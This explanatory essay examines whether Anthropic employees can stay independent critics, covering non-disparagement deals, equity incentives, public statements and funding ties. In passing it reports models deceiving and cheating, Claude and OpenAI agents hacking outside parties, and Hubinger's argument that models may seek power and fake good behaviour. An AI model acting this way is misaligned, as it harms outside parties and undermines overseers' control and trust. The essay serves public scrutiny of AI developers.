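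A treaty would be a form of what Carlsmith calls capability restraint, which means slowing or halting the development of more powerful AI, ideally by enforced agreement. He supports restraint but doesn't think people always need to leave a company to work toward it, since a frontier company can share evidence of danger and back regulation. Employees can also act together. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that about 1,337 people, including senior staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a statement asking the US government to help pace AI progress. But signing a statement takes much less effort than spending years on a treaty. Carlsmith is also wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic doing good things at a crippling cost to its business.

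He thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world, but is less sure than he would like to be. He doesn't treat this doubt as decisive, because a person can do good work inside a harmful institution. That seems right for a single hire, and his case for taking this job is fairly strong. His case is a much weaker defence of Anthropic hiring many safety researchers, because many others can make the same case about their own jobs.

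Suppose ten independent experts can judge Anthropic's safety claims and proper scrutiny needs at least five. Anthropic makes offers to six of them in the same month. Each reasons correctly that if only they leave, nine will remain, which is plenty. But if all six accept, only four will remain, a result none of them wanted. Offers spread over several years can have the same result if the people who left early don't come back when independent experts become scarce.

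Carlsmith partly anticipates this in his footnotes. He admits that the concentration of talent is one reason Anthropic might be bad for the world, and that it complicates his test of imagining today's AI industry without Anthropic. He feels worse about that world, but says that imagining it properly requires asking what all of Anthropic's current staff would be doing instead.

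## Can people who work at Anthropic still criticise it?

The loss of independent experts would matter less if those who joined Anthropic could still judge it honestly in public. A contract or money might stop them, or they might come to agree with their colleagues. Even those who keep their own opinions lend the company some credibility by working there.

### Contracts and permission to publish

Carlsmith had written publicly about AI for years, so he settled the rules for his writing before he joined Anthropic. He needs the company's approval for anything specifically about his work there, such as Claude's constitution. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also keeps the communications team informally updated on the AI pieces he is planning. If he can't do roughly the public writing he wants, he will treat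 that as a strong reason to leave.

Carlsmith's terms are fairly generous, but the exception covers the subject he will know best. If Anthropic put something reckless into Claude's constitution, he would be one of the few people able to explain the problem, and he would need the company's approval to publish that explanation. Other employees' terms may differ.

Employees also have to keep secrets. Carlsmith doesn't expect this to affect his writing on broader questions much, and he is probably right. But criticising a particular decision often requires details that an employee can't reveal, such as what a test found or who overruled whom.

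A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise an employer, and it can still apply after the person leaves. In 2024, soon after OpenAI's use of these agreements became a scandal, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a lot of money to sign one and keep it secret. He said he couldn't share his evidence.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the US. He said that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, had never tied these terms to equity that employees already owned, that it had begun removing them that June, and that it would not enforce the old ones against anyone raising safety concerns. He added that people who had signed were free to say so, and he regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about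 this. Habryka called that a lie, because the agreements he had seen plainly forbade people to mention them. The company then said it wasn't denying that it had offered confidential agreements.

Neel Nanda left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months and received a cash payment as part of an agreement with the company. *Neel Nanda's Shortform* quotes the agreement's non-disparagement clause, in which he and Anthropic each promised not to make "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the other. The clause ruled out true criticisms as well as false ones, but he could still report crimes and make disclosures protected by British law. A separate clause kept the agreement secret. Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer to advise him, and it released him from both clauses when he asked.

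Once he was free to speak, Nanda wrote that he was broadly a fan of Anthropic. His biggest criticism was that it seemed willing to push AI capabilities forward and make the race worse, without a clear public explanation. The agreement had hidden very little in his case, but readers who don't know about such agreements will take a former employee's silence to mean there is nothing to complain about.

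A commenter with a startup defended Anthropic, saying that both severance templates he had received contained the same two clauses. Someone who refused to sign would usually lose a few weeks' or months' pay. Templates like these probably explain how the clauses got into Anthropic's contracts, though McCandlish accepted that using them routinely conflicted with the company's mission. Carlsmith writes that the secret agreements were bad, but that Anthropic has stopped using them and no longer enforces the old ones.

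### Money

Money is probably a bigger problem now. Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day when the company went public in November. Many employees must now be rich, with much of their wealth still in Anthropic shares.

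Employees' direct incentive to protect the share price by not criticising Anthropic is weaker than it might seem. If an employee owns $10 million of shares, a criticism that lowered the price by 1% would cost them $100,000, but it would also take $15 billion off the company's value, which one researcher's blog post is very unlikely to do. The employee has more reason to worry about losing their job and any unvested shares, which they receive only if they stay long enough. Owning shares also gives people a motive to think well of the company, and they may not notice how this affects their judgment.

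Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher, gave up his Anthropic equity when he resigned in September 2026. He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he left two months before any of it would have vested. His case shows that money doesn't keep everyone quiet. But he had been at Anthropic for only four months and still had equity in OpenAI, so we can't infer much from it about researchers who have most of their savings in Anthropic.

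Carlsmith plans to arrange his life so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its equity lose value, but he admits that some risk of bias remains. He notes that outsiders who own AI stocks have a similar conflict of interest. But an employee with influence over safety decisions can affect the trade-off between safety and the share price much more directly.

Anthropic seems to be aware of the problem. In a culture interview, it asks all candidates about putting the mission ahead of the future share price, according to Axios' *Anthropic job candidates face blunt money question* (2026). A source also told Axios that Dario Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. The interview probably doesn't help much, since any sensible candidate can guess the answer Anthropic wants.

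### Agreeing with colleagues

Employees may also stop criticising Anthropic because they have come to share its opinions. Carlsmith takes this risk seriously. He published many of his core views before joining, so readers can see whether they change, and he intends to stay in touch with people who think differently. But he won't promise that his views will never move closer to his colleagues', because they might convince him. That is reasonable, though if his views do change, outsiders can't easily tell whether he has learned something or just absorbed the opinions around him.

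Leike has become more optimistic about alignment. In *Alignment is not solved*, he recalls that deception and cheating by several companies' models in early 2025 made him nervous enough to write an internal memo. He now says the memo "didn't age well". He may have responded to better evidence about the models, but spending every day with optimistic colleagues could have had the same effect.

Some people who replied to Nanda worried about researchers deferring to their leaders on policy. He had said that he was somewhat sad about public comments by Dario Amodei and Jack Clark that it was too early to regulate AI, but that policy wasn't his field. One commenter thought many technical researchers reasoned this way, including those at Anthropic. The safety community had once hoped they would quit or blow the whistle if the company betrayed its principles. But researchers who leave policy to their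 leaders might not notice if Anthropic worked to weaken regulation.

Outsiders may also take a respected researcher's presence at Anthropic as an endorsement of the company. Carlsmith wrote his post about the move partly to explain how far his endorsement went. He feels better about Anthropic than about some of its competitors, but he is substantially more worried about misaligned AI than he thinks the typical person there is, and might push harder for regulation. He won't feel obliged to defend the company or to speak out every time he disagrees with it, so his silence about a decision doesn't show whether he supports it. Most people who see his name on a staff list won't know this, because they won't have read the post.

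### What employees have said in public

Anthropic's researchers still say very alarming things in public. Shortly before he joined, Carlsmith wrote that Anthropic had a serious chance of causing, or playing an important part in, human extinction or disempowerment.

Hubinger published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* in November 2025, adapting it from a document he had written for Anthropic's staff. He thinks that current models are mostly well aligned, but that developers haven't yet met the hard part of the problem, because people can still check what the models do. He worries most about training models on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business. Money and power help with almost any such task, so a model may learn to seek them. It may then fake good behaviour, as he had warned in 2019. In early 2024 he put the chance of a catastrophic problem of this kind at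 20–25%. He thanked 19 people for their comments, including Leike, Olah and Jared Kaplan, who are among Anthropic's most senior people.

Hubinger was blunter after Coxon resigned. Coxon had accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of acting irresponsibly, and had written that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone. Hubinger replied that Coxon was right about what they believed, and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. According to Stanciuc, Hubinger added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to have one. But he said he believed the company was trying its best, so he didn't accept all of Coxon's accusation.

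*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another research team at Anthropic, joined in, speaking in a personal capacity. Marks said that more senior employees tended to be more worried, and that companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

These statements are good evidence that Anthropic's staff can voice alarm about AI in general, but much weaker evidence that they can oppose the company's decisions. Someone who says that AI might kill everyone isn't accusing a particular manager of a mistake. The warning also fits Anthropic's case for existing, which is that a dangerous technology needs a careful company leading its development. Hubinger wrote that developers were clearly moving towards the kind of training he fears most, but he responded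 with a list of research projects and did not ask Anthropic to hold back.

Examples of employees publicly opposing a particular decision are hard to find. Carlsmith comes closest. He criticises the secret agreements, calls McCandlish's comment about them misleading, and says it would be bad if Anthropic had made and broken a promise to early investors not to push the frontier. But he wrote this before his first day, mostly about events from years earlier.

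People who resign haven't been much more specific. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left in February 2026, wrote that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", but Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* criticised his letter for giving no specifics. Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he feared what racing would lead to later. There may have been few bad decisions for either of them to report, and confidentiality could also explain some of the vagueness.

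Nathan Calvin, an outsider, published a detailed list of complaints in October 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces it. Calvin objected that Anthropic had dropped its commitments in the Responsible Scaling Policy to slow or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. He also cited a letter to Congress that blamed a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude hacked outside parties. The company later walked back the letter. Calvin also complained about a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law.

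Dario Amodei answered at length. In Mowshowitz's summary, he conceded that Anthropic could have handled the letter and the bill better, defended the policy change as necessary for flexibility, and pointed to safety measures that had cost the company money. So detailed criticism can get a serious response from Anthropic's chief executive. Calvin needed no inside information to write his list, so confidentiality doesn't explain why nobody at Anthropic seems to have published a similar one.

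Employees may prefer to object inside the company. In the 2024 discussion, one employee said people occasionally raised safety concerns in company chat channels, and described an anonymous line for reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. At the time, reports went to McCandlish or to the board, where Daniela Amodei handled them. A reader pointed out that someone with a complaint about her or her brother might want another option, and the employee promised to suggest one. Internal objections may well change what Anthropic does, but outsiders can't tell how often.

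### Joe Benton's move to METR

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August 2026 to join METR, the nonprofit that had reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report. Hubinger had been his manager. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that many of his former colleagues were terrified by the risks of what they were building. They felt they could either stop and let less conscientious people take over, or continue and perhaps take part in enormous harm.

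Benton supports capability restraint, but he doubts governments will find the will for it while "the frontier is invisible to everyone outside the companies". A company could lose control of its AI without the public knowing. He wants companies to disclose how fast their systems are improving, report accidents and near misses, and let independent assessors check their safety frameworks. He says the problem is not about one company, though he thinks Anthropic was partly lucky to avoid an incident as severe as the one in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

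Benton left Anthropic for an organisation that checks the company's work, so some talent does leave. One departure can't make up for years of hiring in the other direction. But his reasons count for a lot, because he knew how candid people like Hubinger were and still thought the public needed independent checks.

### Donors who own Anthropic shares

Much of the funding for independent checks may soon come from people who own Anthropic shares. Transformer reports that all seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Forbes estimated early in 2026 that each owned just over 1.8% of the company. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the pledges would be worth about $150 billion, or somewhat less if new shares have diluted the founders' stakes. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, gave a little over $140 million to technical AI safety work in 2025, about a thousandth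 of what the pledges would be worth.

An EA Forum essay argues that this money could make nonprofits dependent on the company they are supposed to watch. It compares them to a research institute that takes money from a drug company and then evaluates its drugs. The drugs may be good and the researchers honest, but the institute will find it harder to say that a drug doesn't work. This can happen without any threats, because donors who worked at the same company, and who have similar friends and beliefs, will tend to like the same projects. A group that helps Anthropic test its models will probably raise money more easily than one that wants to shut it down.

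The author predicts that over the next five years, money from Anthropic shares will provide more than 40% of funding for AI safety nonprofits, and groups that call for binding limits on AI companies will grow more slowly than average. The author would admit to being wrong if more than half of the funding came from outside the industry and the nonprofits' findings led to binding constraints on Anthropic. These tests are useful, though a campaigning group could grow slowly for many other reasons.

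The author also concedes that governments are spending more on AI safety, and that foundations with no ties to effective altruism, such as Hewlett and MacArthur, have started to fund it. The author accepts that the big funders may already have good rules on conflicts of interest, that Anthropic's employees disagree with one another, and that some may give to groups that want to pause AI.

More than half of the charitable money for AI safety comes from one foundation, Good Ventures, through Coefficient Giving. A few hundred new donors with different opinions would make nonprofits less dependent on Good Ventures, and individuals can pay for lobbying that a private foundation can't. But Good Ventures' money came mainly from Facebook shares, while the new donors would have much of their wealth in Anthropic, which the nonprofits are judging. Government institutes don't need to please donors.
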